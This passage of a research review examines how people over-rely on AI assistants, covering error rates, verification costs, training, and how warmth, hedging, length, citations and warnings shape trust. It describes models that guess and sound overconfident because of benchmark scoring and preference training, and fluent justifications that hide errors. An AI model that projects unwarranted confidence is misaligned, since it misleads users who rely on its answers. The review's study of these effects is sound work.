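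Skipping a check may be reasonable for the person who skips it but bad for everyone else. An employee might save two minutes this way and leave a client with ten hours of repairs. For that employee, *L* is close to zero unless someone notices. According to Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*, a March 2026 paper found that service workers neglected to validate AI output mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. Axios adds that double-checking can use up the hours AI was supposed to save. If a workplace has already counted those hours as savings, people will be under pressure to skip the checks.

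### How often are assistants wrong?

No single error rate applies to all the questions people ask. The table applies the rule to four published error rates, assuming a two-minute check that finds 80% of errors.

| Task | System | Error rate | A check pays if a mistake costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying relevant conditions in medical scenarios | Language models working alone | About 5% | 49 minutes |
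| Telling real news items from fake ones | GPT-4o with web search | 11% (6 of 55) | 23 minutes |
| Legal research | Tools that retrieve real legal documents | 17% to 33% | 8 to 15 minutes |
| Small visual details in films | Step 3.5 Flash | Nearly 100% | 2.5 minutes |

The news figure comes from Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, the MIT study described at the end of this section. The other three come from studies in earlier sections. The four figures measure different things, and none is a good estimate for the leading assistants of late 2026, which are probably more accurate on most of these tasks. The film figure comes from a model that the researchers chose because it failed.

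Error rates also go out of date quickly. *The Decision to Verify* was meant to use questions that earlier chatbots with web search had failed to answer, but newer ones could answer most of them, so five of the study's six questions had to be written for it.

An answer can also be right overall but contain a false detail. When Jones and colleagues instructed OpenAI's GPT-5 to argue for the correct answer to a question, it made a false statement in 4.8% of conversations. Nearly half of these concerned whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it were shrunk to the same size. The model got the answer right but gave a height for the shrunken Mount Everest that was several times too high. That error wouldn't matter to someone who wanted only the answer, but someone who copied the calculation into a lesson would pass it on.

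Users rarely know how likely the AI is to answer their particular question correctly, and published test scores are little help. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) raises the question of what a score of 85% on MMLU, a standard test of models' knowledge, would mean to an everyday user. Such a score gives almost no indication of whether the model will correctly answer a question about a tenancy agreement.

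People also generalise, often wrongly, from what they have seen a model do. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) points out that people who watch a model write poems and answer intricate questions understandably assume it won't fail at simple arithmetic. They can't rely on how sure the model seems either, because its confidence often doesn't match its accuracy, which *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) calls miscalibration.

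*The Decision to Verify* shows that people can be poor at estimating how difficult a question is for a chatbot. Participants who rated a question as hard for the chatbot were more likely to reject a wrong answer, but also much more likely to reject a right one. Their difficulty ratings affected whether they agreed with an answer more than its correctness did.

People can judge an assistant's overall reliability better with feedback, which they rarely get outside a laboratory. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, participants learned the right answer after every conversation, and their later ratings of how often the assistant had been wrong closely tracked its actual error rate.

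### What does training achieve?

Lessons about AI improve people's understanding of it, but there is much less evidence that they help people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Lessons should help with this if people misjudge AI because they don't understand it.

*Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* (2026) compares what 162 students wrote before and after a lesson about why language models produce false or strange text. Mentions of misconceptions fell from 37 to 10. One misconception was that the model searches the web. Many chatbots now do this, so even correct lessons about AI can quickly become outdated. The answers show what students understood, but a student who can explain why models invent facts may still copy an invented fact into an essay.

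In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants who learned about AI by acting out the training of a language model scored higher on an AI literacy scale than a control group (55.2 against 51.4). The gains were largest on knowledge of data and programming. The groups did not differ significantly on the two items about AI persuasion, which are the closest to over-reliance (5.53 against 5.42, and 5.50 against 5.37).

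*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) is more encouraging because it measures behaviour. A two-hour workshop changed how middle-school pupils used a language model in a science task, at least in the short term. The paper argues that pupils may know how to question an explanation but fail to do so when a model's answer is fluent, so lessons should have them practise questioning as well as teach them how AI works. This seems right, though the change may not last.

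Another approach is to sort a particular model's mistakes into patterns, such as errors on a certain kind of arithmetic, and teach users to watch for them. Stringham and colleagues examined why earlier attempts had not fully succeeded. They found that such patterns exist, but that automated methods for discovering them gave mixed results. In their own user study, teaching the patterns improved results on a new measure of how well the teaching worked, but it did not improve the accuracy of people and AI working together.

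Longer training doesn't guarantee protection either. The doctors in the Pakistani trial described earlier had completed 20 hours of AI training, and wrong recommendations still lowered their scores. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it's unclear whether the training made the drop smaller.

People who know more about chatbots seem to have an advantage. In *The Decision to Verify*, those who rated their chatbot knowledge one standard deviation higher had about 50% higher odds of finding the right answer when the chatbot was wrong, and were not significantly less accurate when it was right. They were not significantly more likely to check, so extra searching probably doesn't explain the advantage. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) likewise proposes that literacy changes how students use AI instead of making them use it less.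 But people who choose to learn about chatbots may differ from others in many ways, so people who are sent on a course may not gain the same advantage.

Training can also do harm if it makes people reject right answers. In another invented example, 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong. Training raises the share of wrong answers that people reject from 20% to 50%, but it also raises the share of right answers they reject from 5% to 10%. People would then accept 15 fewer wrong answers and reject about 48 more right ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much worse it is to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one.

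In Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, participants received feedback after each conversation. When they later disagreed with the assistant, they sided with it 90% of the time if it had always been right before, and 55% of the time if it had been right half the time. Learning about the errors therefore made people much more likely to resist its advice. But across both groups, they accepted the assistant's final advice 78% of the time when it was right and 63% when it was wrong, which suggests they weren't very good at telling which advice to resist.

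Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that none of this settles whether teaching people how models fail would make them more willing to say "I don't know".

### Does "always verify" teach people to trust AI?

Universities and employers often tell people to verify everything an AI system produces. Rowe, in *"Always verify AI" trains students to trust it more, not less*, argues that this advice backfires as models improve. Institutions hope that verifying will teach students a skill and also lead them to distrust the AI when they catch its mistakes. But as errors become rarer and harder to spot, most checks find nothing, and each of those makes the student a little more trusting. Checking also takes effort, and Rowe thinks students will gradually stop doing it because it is so rarely rewarded, a process psychologists call extinction.

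The essay reports no data, but the rule for checking helps show where its argument is strong. Suppose an assistant is wrong 5% of the time and a student's checks catch one error in five. The student will find about one error per 100 answers and may conclude that the assistant is 99% accurate, when it is 95% accurate. That 1% is *p* × *d*, the error rate times the share of errors the checks catch. The student needs it to decide whether the same kind of check is worth repeating, but it is the wrong number for deciding whether to rely on an answer that has passed the check when a grade, or later a patient's treatment, is at stake.

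The argument is weaker where it treats growing trust as a mistake. If a model's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, people should trust it more and check it less often. As the first section showed, they can then accept fewer errors overall even if they miss a larger share of them. If a two-minute check found only 20% of the remaining errors, it would be worth doing only if a mistake wasted almost 17 hours. Students who stopped checking routine answers would then have correctly learned that the checks were rarely worth the time, though they would still need to recognise the exceptions.

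Jones and colleagues' experiments partly test whether seeing an assistant proved right makes people more likely to accept its next wrong answer. In the first experiment, participants who had seen the assistant proved right four times in a row then accepted 96% of its wrong answers, compared with 71% for those who had seen it proved right half the time. These figures support the claim, but they come from only 24 and 21 cases, and from questions on which people had been least sure of their own answers.

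The experiments don't show that a good record adds much to the trust people start with. In the fourth experiment, people in both groups combined sided with the assistant in 83% of first disagreements. In the group where it had always been right, people sided with it in 90% of final disagreements, a difference that could be due to chance. A later comparison that adjusted for how often the assistant was right in these disagreements found a rise from 74% to 90%, but the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance. Many people trust a chatbot from the first conversation, so a verification exercise can't increase their trust much further.

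Those experiments also gave participants the right answers, whereas Rowe is concerned with students who have to find the errors themselves. Participants in *The Decision to Verify* got no such feedback, and they were as likely to open non-AI pages on later questions as on earlier ones. This is weak evidence against a rapid loss of the habit of checking, but there were only six questions, and the chatbot was wrong far more often than the tools Rowe has in mind.

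Rowe still wants schools to teach verification. Students would learn which claims they can check independently, and practise where a check gives a clear result. A teacher might, for example, plant an error in every tenth answer and reveal it afterwards. This would reward checking but also teach students to expect more errors than they will meet outside the classroom.

### The four-week MIT study

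Rani and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab followed 67 people through three sessions over four weeks. In each session, people first judged alone whether four news items (each a headline with a picture) were real or fake. They then discussed the same items with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of the right answer, and judged them again. Finally, they judged new items without help.

Talking to the chatbot raised accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points. But people were 15.3 percentage points less accurate in week 4 than in week 0 on the new items at the end of each session, and nearly all of the decline was on fake items.

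MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes this as a decline "compared to before the study started", but both measurements came just after people had used the chatbot. People's accuracy at the start of each session, before they used the chatbot, is a better test of lasting skill. It was 6.8 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, but the margin of error runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7, so the true change may have been zero. Rani and colleagues suggest that the steeper decline after using the chatbot may partly reflect short-term dependency or fatigue, and that people recovered somewhat between sessions.

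The study had no group that judged the news without a chatbot, so it can't show that the chatbot caused either decline. People may have grown bored, or some of the later news items may have been harder, since there were only 49. Of the 105 people who started, 28 dropped out and the researchers excluded another 10 for failing attention checks, so those who remained may not be typical.

The participants' written comments are also hard to interpret. Rani and colleagues used them to sort people into five groups by how their attitudes changed, and put 21% in a group that became dependent on the AI. But they quote very similar remarks from the same participant as examples of both growing scepticism and growing dependence. Participants used more phrases of agreement with the chatbot over the weeks, but did not question it any less.

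The study provides even less evidence about whether people stop checking AI answers. The researchers removed the six news items that their system had got wrong, so people had good reason to agree with it, and the study didn't test whether they would accept its errors. It measured how well they could spot fake news on their own, which is a different skill from deciding when to doubt a chatbot. It also involved only three sessions in a month, while some people use a chatbot several times a day. To find out whether regular use makes people check less, researchers would have to follow them for much longer, with an assistant that is occasionally wrong, and record how often they look things up.

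## How much depends on how the answer is presented?

In *The Decision to Verify*, a friendlier tone roughly doubled the odds that people agreed with a chatbot's wrong answers. Being one standard deviation more trusting of chatbots had about the same effect. If the result holds, a single design choice can matter about as much as a user's attitude. Companies decide how friendly and confident their chatbots sound, how much they write and whether they cite sources, but the evidence is much better for some features of an answer than for others.

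### Warmth

The researchers had a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rewrite neutral answers to the experiment's six questions in a warm style. Each warm answer opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and ended by offering to explore the topic further. Each participant saw only one style, chosen at random.

The odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were 2.05 times as high when the chatbot was warm as when it was neutral. At that ratio, someone who would agree with 40% of a neutral chatbot's wrong answers would agree with about 58% of a warm one's. The estimate is rough, because its margin of error runs from a trivial increase in the odds to a nearly fourfold one.

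The researchers stress that warmth mattered when the chatbot was wrong. But the estimate for right answers was almost identical (an odds ratio of 1.93) and only narrowly missed statistical significance. Warmth seems more likely to make people agree more in general. If so, a warm tone from a chatbot that is usually right would lead people to accept more right answers as well as more wrong ones.

Warmth did not significantly lower accuracy, even when the chatbot was wrong. Each question had four options, so some people who agreed with the warm chatbot would probably have picked a different wrong answer otherwise. Warmth also had no detectable effect on how often people checked the chatbot's answers. The researchers conclude that warmth works subconsciously, partly because only seven participants mentioned it when explaining how they decided whether to trust the chatbot. This is weak evidence,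 since people leave a lot out of short written answers.

The experiment may understate the effect of tone because it didn't include a cold chatbot. Participants rated the neutral chatbot 4.78 out of 7 for warmth and the warm one 5.66.

People who consulted other AI tools, such as another chatbot or Google's AI summaries, were more accurate, and the researchers suggest this as a way to verify answers. Their own analysis gives two reasons to doubt it. First, people who generally opened more AI pages did better, but a given person did no better on the questions where they opened more than usual, so more capable users may simply open more AI pages. Second, opening more AI pages was clearly linked to accuracy only when the experiment's chatbot was right, and in those cases a second AI tool may often have confirmed its answer. When the chatbot was wrong, opening more AI pages made no detectable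 difference.

### "I'm not sure, but…"

The evidence for hedged wording is better. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources they liked. One group had no AI. The others saw answers collected from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, four right and four wrong. For two of these groups, the researchers hedged half of the answers, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but…").

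Kim and colleagues report how often people agreed with the AI and how often they were right. Because the questions had two possible answers and the AI was wrong on half of them, these figures also give a rough follow rate for wrong answers. Let *R* be the share of right answers that people agreed with and *W* the share of wrong ones:

- Agreement = (*R* + *W*) ÷ 2
- Accuracy = (*R* + 1 − *W*) ÷ 2
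- So *W* = agreement − accuracy + 0.5, and *R* = agreement + accuracy − 0.5

The last two columns of the table come from this calculation. They are approximate, because the published averages are estimates from statistical models.

| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | About 83% | About 34% |
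| Plain answers | 80.9% | 63.9% | About 95% | About 67% |
| "I'm not sure, but…" on half | 74.8% | 72.8% | About 98% | About 52% |
| "It's not clear, but…" on half | 77.6% | 67.9% | About 96% | About 60% |

The first-person hedge cut agreement with wrong answers by about 15 points without reducing agreement with right ones. This is surprising because the researchers added the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than a plain one.

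The hedges probably helped by prompting some people to look elsewhere. In the first-person group, people said they had searched the internet for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of plain ones. A search can show whether an answer is right, so a hedge can help even if it carries no information itself. They were also about as accurate on plain answers as on hedged ones, which suggests that seeing some hedges made them warier of the whole system.

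Hedging only some answers may make people more likely to agree with the rest. In the impersonal group, people agreed with 70.9% of hedged answers and 84.7% of unhedged ones. The second rate is higher than in the group that never saw a hedge, though the difference is small and could be chance. Perhaps an unhedged answer looks more certain next to hedged ones. If so, a chatbot that hedges in the wrong places could make its unhedged errors more convincing.

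Kim and colleagues conclude that the wording of a hedge matters, because only the first-person hedge had a significant effect on agreement and accuracy. But the two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other on either measure, so the impersonal hedge may work nearly as well.

The first-person hedge reduced people's desire to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale. A company that adds such hedges may therefore make its users more accurate but lose some of them to a competitor whose chatbot sounds more certain.

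*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) compares many more phrases. People relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% with "I'm fairly sure it's" and 88% with "I'm sure it's". All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgments per phrase, so the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be due to chance. Hedging had a far larger effect here than in the medical experiment, where people still agreed with 73.4% of answers that began with "I'm not sure" or something similar. Those answers went on to give details and sources, which probably influenced people more than the opening words did.

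### Longer answers

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) varied confidence and length together in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer. Researchers can read this probability as the model's internal confidence, but users normally don't see it. In the experiments, 301 people read a model's answer with an explanation and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

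The researchers tested how well these estimates separated right answers from wrong ones. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. When people saw the models' ordinary explanations, their estimates were higher for the right answer only 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The explanations left out useful information that the models had about their own reliability.

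In the second set of experiments, the researchers prompted the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and to give a long explanation, a short one or none. One model's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. People were more confident in answers with surer wording and in those with longer explanations. But longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates were higher for the right answer in 54% of pairs with long explanations and 57% with no explanation.

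People may take length as a sign of effort or knowledge, since someone who knows little about a subject usually has less to say about it, but a language model can write 115 words about anything. Anthropic found that users questioned Claude less when it produced a finished-looking document, which may have a similar cause.

Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a chatbot whose wording matched its internal confidence by keeping only the cases where the two agreed, such as when a model with low confidence said it wasn't sure. People's estimates of how likely an answer was to be right became more accurate and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. But when people had to choose an answer themselves, they did not get more questions right. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose another, they were right 33% of the time,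 while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

These participants could recognise a doubtful answer but had only their own knowledge to replace it with. Kim and colleagues' participants could search the web, and they did get more questions right. A hedge probably helps most when people can check another source.

### Why models sound too sure

Current models don't reliably hedge when they should. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites research in which models gave near-maximum confidence, 94% on average, no matter how good their explanations were. It also cites a finding that models are less likely to explain probabilities when a situation is more severe or the user sounds anxious, which may be when people most need those explanations. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) notes that phrases such as "I think" and "probably" often fail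 to reflect a model's internal confidence.

Part of the explanation may be how developers score models. Standard benchmarks only measure how many answers a model gets right overall, as Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Justified or Just Convincing?*. On such a test, a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, so guessing raises a model's expected score even when the guess has only a 5% chance of being right. A developer who picks the version with the highest score will therefore tend to pick one that guesses.

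A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If each one costs *k* points, a guess earns *q* − (1 − *q*) × *k* on average, so it pays only when:

- *q* > *k* ÷ (1 + *k*)

A model that loses one point for a wrong answer should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right, the same threshold people faced in the film-trivia experiments. With a three-point penalty, the threshold is 75%. The same rule can apply during training if the developer rewards right answers and treats wrong answers and refusals alike.

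This accounts for guessing, but a model could still label its guesses as guesses. Training on human preferences may discourage that. In this training, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the sort they prefer. If they prefer answers that sound sure, the model will learn to sound sure. This is plausible because Kim and colleagues' participants were less keen to use a system that hedged in the first person, though they were not rating answers for training.

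### Showing uncertainty in numbers

A product could display a model's confidence separately instead of relying on the answer's wording to convey it. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested three ways of doing this in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, an experiment in which 192 people answered eight medical questions. The AI answers they saw came from GPT-4o mini, and half were wrong. One group saw no measure of uncertainty, one saw a single score for the whole answer, one saw a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, and one saw uncertain words shaded red.

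None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more, whether or not it was correct. Scores for each reasoning step did not change how often people agreed with the AI, but led them to do fewer web searches and open fewer of the links provided. A score for the whole answer made people less confident in their own answers without changing how often they agreed with the AI.

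The shading may have backfired because of how the researchers calculated it. They defined a word's uncertainty as one minus the probability the model gave it, so a word with a probability of 90% showed 10% uncertainty. This measures how predictable the word is, not how likely the claim is to be true. A model may split its probability between "large" and "big", where the choice doesn't matter, and then give a false drug name a probability near 100%. Readers who see red on "large" and none on the drug name could easily conclude that the name is correct.

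The three displays also differed in appearance and in how the researchers obtained the scores, so the level of detail may not explain the different results. Villavicencio and colleagues varied these deliberately to reflect how such scores work in practice, and they did not select answers for which the scores were accurate. Their results therefore apply to the uncertainty displays that developers can easily build today. A display with more accurate scores might do better.

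### Reading the list of sources

Citations let people check an AI's answer, but people often judge the sources without opening them. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants clicked a link in roughly a third of the AI's answers, yet for about two-thirds of the answers they said they had relied on their own reading of the linked sources. One participant explained that if a link's title gave the same answer as the AI, "then I assumed it was the right answer".

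A follow-up, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), tested the effect of sources directly. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports that people relied less on wrong answers when the answers listed sources, although they clicked on one only 22% to 28% of the time. Warren and colleagues suspect that much of the benefit came from how credible the sources looked. The researchers had also made sure that the linked pages contained correct information, so anyone who opened one after a wrong answer had a good chance of finding the error. A real chatbot may cite a poor page, or a good page that doesn't support its claim.

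Participants in Warren and colleagues' study cared a great deal about who had published the evidence. The researchers withheld this information, so many participants tried to infer the source from the format, the language and especially the presence of statistics. One wrote that they sided with the AI if the evidence had "actual numbers and data from respectable sources", although nothing on the screen identified a source. If people treat numbers as a sign of reliability, a chatbot can gain credibility just by quoting passages full of them.

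### Citations and doctors

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence on citations in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They built a system called CORA, which searches guidelines and textbooks on skin disease, gives an answer and shows the passages it used. Each of 46 doctors from 21 countries answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for 736 decisions in total. The doctors first answered each question alone. They then saw CORA's answer and cited passages, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and kept or changed their own.

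The 46 doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%; 37 of them improved and one got worse. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

The table shows the decisions in which only the doctor or only CORA was right at first. The first row corresponds to relative AI reliance (RAIR), and the second to relative self-reliance (RSR).

| | Doctor judged at least one citation supportive | Doctor judged none supportive |
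|---|---|---|
| CORA right, doctor first wrong: switched to CORA's answer | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.0% (17 of 50) |
| CORA wrong, doctor first right: kept own answer | 34.8% (8 of 23) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

Doctors usually followed CORA when they thought a citation supported its answer, whether or not the answer was right. A passage about the right disease or drug can seem to support an answer without containing the fact needed to settle the question. Chanda and colleagues argue that such a citation may be more dangerous than no citation, because it makes a wrong answer look verified.

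The second row is based on only 48 decisions. If three more doctors in its first cell had kept their answers, the rate there would have been 48% instead of 35%. Even so, the difference between 8 of 23 and 23 of 25 is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

The cause of the difference is less clear, because the doctors rated the citations themselves after seeing CORA's answer. A doctor who was already wavering might have found both the answer and the citation convincing, while one who was sure of their original answer might have dismissed both. In that case, the citations would have changed few minds, even though the doctors' ratings of them correlated with their final decisions. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but they write in their abstract that resistance "fell from 92% to 34.8%", which sounds as if the citations caused the drop.

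The same counts suggest that following a supported answer was usually the better choice. Among the disagreements in the left column, CORA was right 121 times and the doctor 23 times. Even in the right column, CORA was right twice as often as the doctor. Overall, doctors kept a wrong answer 61 times when CORA had the right one, and gave up a right answer 17 times when CORA had a wrong one. The counts imply that CORA alone was right in about 87.5% of these decisions, so doctors would have scored about five points higher by always accepting its answer. Under-reliance lowered their accuracy more than over-reliance did, though accepting a wrong recommendation could still harm a patient.

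The experiment can't show whether the citations caused the gain in accuracy. No group saw CORA's answers without citations, and some doctors might have corrected themselves just by thinking again. The doctors also had to judge every passage, with relevant sentences already highlighted, and most people give a chatbot's links much less attention. In ordinary use, the names and titles of sources may matter more and their contents less. Chanda and colleagues cite an earlier study in which even randomly chosen citations increased people's stated trust in an answer.

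### Do explanations help?

In several experiments, explanations made people more likely to agree with an AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Zhu and colleagues include *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* among the studies that found this. Chanda and colleagues cite research in which radiologists deferred more quickly to an AI's diagnosis, correct or incorrect, when they saw a heatmap explaining it.

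A chatbot's explanation usually supports the answer it has already given. Even if the answer is wrong, a fluent model will still produce a reasonable-sounding explanation, and a reader who doesn't know the subject can judge only how reasonable it sounds. Explanations are more useful when they contain something the reader can test, such as a calculation, a quotation to compare with its source, or two statements that contradict each other.

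Warren and colleagues ran an experiment in which such tests were easy. They showed 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with an AI verdict, a percentage for the AI's certainty, and two pieces of evidence that opened with a click. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants had up to five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research. (This is the experiment behind the link between stated trust and behaviour in the section on measurement. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis submitted in July 2026, reprints it.)

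One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, and another saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain.

| | Uncertainty explained | Verdict explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 71.4% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 32.1% | 39.5% | 35.5% |
| Opened all the evidence | 55% | 57% | 83% |

The researchers had expected explanations of uncertainty to reduce over-reliance. The 32.1% figure is consistent with that, but the groups did not differ by a statistically significant amount in how often they used the AI's verdict. All three groups used right verdicts about 37 to 39 percentage points more often than wrong ones, so neither kind of explanation made people noticeably better at telling the two apart.

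The explanations led people to open less evidence, apparently without making them worse at spotting wrong verdicts. Many may have read enough in the explanation, or in one document, to decide. Some used the explanation itself to check the verdict. One participant wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic."

Others found the explanations of uncertainty confusing. In one example, the claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The AI rated it false with 31% certainty, partly because the evidence contained the words "never generate", which came from a headline debunking the claim. The explanation may well have described the model's uncertainty accurately, but it would not have helped many readers judge the claim.

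People in this experiment were far more selective, and checked far more, than people in most of the others. Only three of the 208 never opened any evidence. Having the evidence on the same page probably helped a great deal, since someone who has to find and read a page on another website may not bother. The researchers had also told participants that their job was to decide whether to rely on the AI, and participants could choose "do more research" without having to do any.

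### Measuring whether errors are visible

Zhu and colleagues propose a measure of whether a model's justifications help people tell right answers from wrong ones, which they call error verifiability. A reader first judges an answer without its justification. The same reader or another then judges it with the justification. This sorts the answers into four groups, and for each group the researchers calculate the share that readers judge correctly with the justification:

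- *a* = wrong answers that the first reader believed
- *b* = wrong answers that the first reader rejected
- *c* = right answers that the first reader rejected
- *d* = right answers that the first reader believed

Error verifiability is the average, (*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*) ÷ 4. Someone who believes every answer judges all the right ones correctly and all the wrong ones incorrectly, and scores (0 + 0 + 1 + 1) ÷ 4 = 0.5. If the model is right 90% of the time, the same person's judgments will be 90% accurate even though they catch no errors. Giving the four groups equal weight prevents a model's high accuracy from hiding this failure to catch errors.

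Zhu and colleagues asked 19 students who had passed a maths test to judge whether answers to competition problems were correct. The students were right 83.6% of the time without a justification for the answer and 80.9% with one. With about 150 judgments in each condition, the difference is probably noise, but the justifications clearly didn't help much. For the larger comparisons, the researchers replaced people with other language models, whose judgments agreed only moderately with the students'.

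Zhu and colleagues found that models became more accurate during training without becoming easier to check. In one model, preference training made errors harder to spot. Before that stage, the model's justifications helped machine judges catch 71.7% of the wrong maths answers they had first accepted. Afterwards, the figure was 60.2%. The researchers suggest that preference training makes all answers more fluent, including the wrong ones, and so removes clues to mistakes. This is some of the most direct evidence that ordinary training can make a product's mistakes more convincing, although the study tested this on machines rather than human readers.

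The most accurate models tended to give the answers that were hardest to verify. This may be partly because their remaining mistakes are on harder questions, where errors are subtle. Sorting answers by the first reader's judgment only partly corrects for that.

In Zhu and colleagues' study, changing the style of a justification, or adding wording that matched the model's confidence, did not consistently help the judges. This seems to conflict with Steyvers and colleagues, whose participants judged answers better when the wording matched the model's confidence. The results may differ because Zhu and colleagues asked for a yes-or-no verdict. A hedge that lowers someone's estimate from 90% to 70% makes the estimate more accurate but leaves the verdict at "yes".

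Adding information from outside the original justification did help. For maths, Zhu and colleagues had the model compare its solution with other attempts at the same problem and rewrite the justification to expose inconsistencies. For factual questions, they used the results of an external fact-check. Both methods take extra work, and the second needs a reliable source of facts, which a chatbot may not have for the questions it gets wrong.

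### Which effects are causal?

Most of the experiments varied the presentation at random, so they can show that the presentation caused the difference. The table lists what each experiment tested and the system it used.

| Feature | Main result | Assigned at random? | Source of the AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm tone (*The Decision to Verify*) | More agreement with wrong answers | Yes | GPT-4.1 with web search |
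| First-person hedges (Kim and colleagues) | Less agreement, higher accuracy | Yes | Copilot in Bing, July 2023 |
| Longer explanations (Steyvers and colleagues) | More confidence, no better judgment | Yes | GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini |
| Shading uncertain words (Villavicencio and colleagues) | More agreement, no reliable gain in accuracy | Yes | GPT-4o mini |
| Explanations of verdicts or uncertainty (Warren and colleagues) | Less evidence opened, no significant change in over-reliance | Yes | Qwen2.5-14B |
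| Citations that seem supportive (Chanda and colleagues) | More acceptance of right and wrong answers | No, doctors judged them | Llama 4 Scout |
| Consulting other AI tools (*The Decision to Verify*) | Higher accuracy | No, participants chose to | Whatever tools they opened |

None of these experiments tested a leading assistant of late 2026. This matters more for the findings on citations and confidence scores than for those on hedges and length. People probably still respond to "I'm not sure" much as they did in 2023, but the effect of citations depends on how often they support the answer, and the effect of confidence scores depends on how accurate they are.

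Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would show whether citations affect how much people rely on answers. Researchers would randomly pair right and wrong answers with passages that support the answer, contradict it or only concern the same topic, and would show some answers without a citation.

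## Which warnings and interface changes make people check?

A good remedy for over-reliance makes people reject wrong answers without making them reject nearly as many right ones. Some remedies only make people warier of all answers, which usually does more harm than good because most of an assistant's answers are right.

Let *e* be the share of answers that are wrong. Suppose a remedy lowers the follow rate for wrong answers by *w* points and the rate for right answers by *r* points. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, the remedy does more good than harm only when:

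- *e* × *w* > (1 − *e*) × *r*

In an experiment where half the answers are wrong, *w* only has to be larger than *r*. With an assistant that is wrong 5% of the time, *w* has to be more than 19 times *r*, so a remedy that helps in an experiment can do harm in ordinary use. The requirement is less strict when following a wrong answer is much worse than missing a right one, as in prescribing a drug.

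### "Can make mistakes"

Many chatbots always display a notice that they can make mistakes. In principle, the notice makes people think errors are more likely, so checking seems more worthwhile. But it appears with right and wrong answers alike, so it can't help people decide which ones to check.

A warning that appears only on some answers could make people check those answers. Suppose an assistant is wrong 5% of the time, and a product flags 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. A flagged answer would then have a 24% chance of being wrong, compared with about 2% for an unflagged one, though about three in four flags would still be false alarms.

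False alarms are the main reason to expect repeated warnings to lose their effect. Someone who sees the same notice under 100 answers and finds a mistake in only one learns that ignoring it is usually safe. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, call this alarm fatigue and suspect that disclaimers work best on new or occasional users. For chatbots, this is still a prediction. Participants in their experiment answered only four questions, and *The Transparency Trap* (2026), a study in which 52 people rated how disclaimers influenced them, leaves the effect of repetition to future research.

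*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues, tested ChatGPT's standard notice on 186 medical students. The students chose between two diagnoses in each of three cases, then read feedback, supposedly from ChatGPT, that argued for the other one. The notice failed even though the researchers displayed it prominently, so poor visibility is unlikely to explain the result. However, they had written each case to fit both diagnoses, so the trial can't show whether a warning helps people reject advice that is clearly wrong.

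Bo and colleagues could test that. They gave 400 people two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and asked them to count by eye the chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographs of jars. People answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. One group saw plain advice. A second saw a disclaimer at the end of each piece of advice that began "Remember to verify this information". A third saw the model's uncertain words highlighted, and a fourth saw advice that supported an answer without stating it.

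The table covers cases where people first disagreed with the advice. For the jars, following means moving more than halfway towards the AI's number.

| Advice | LSAT: followed right advice | LSAT: followed wrong advice | Jars: followed helpful advice | Jars: followed unhelpful advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 80% | 61% |
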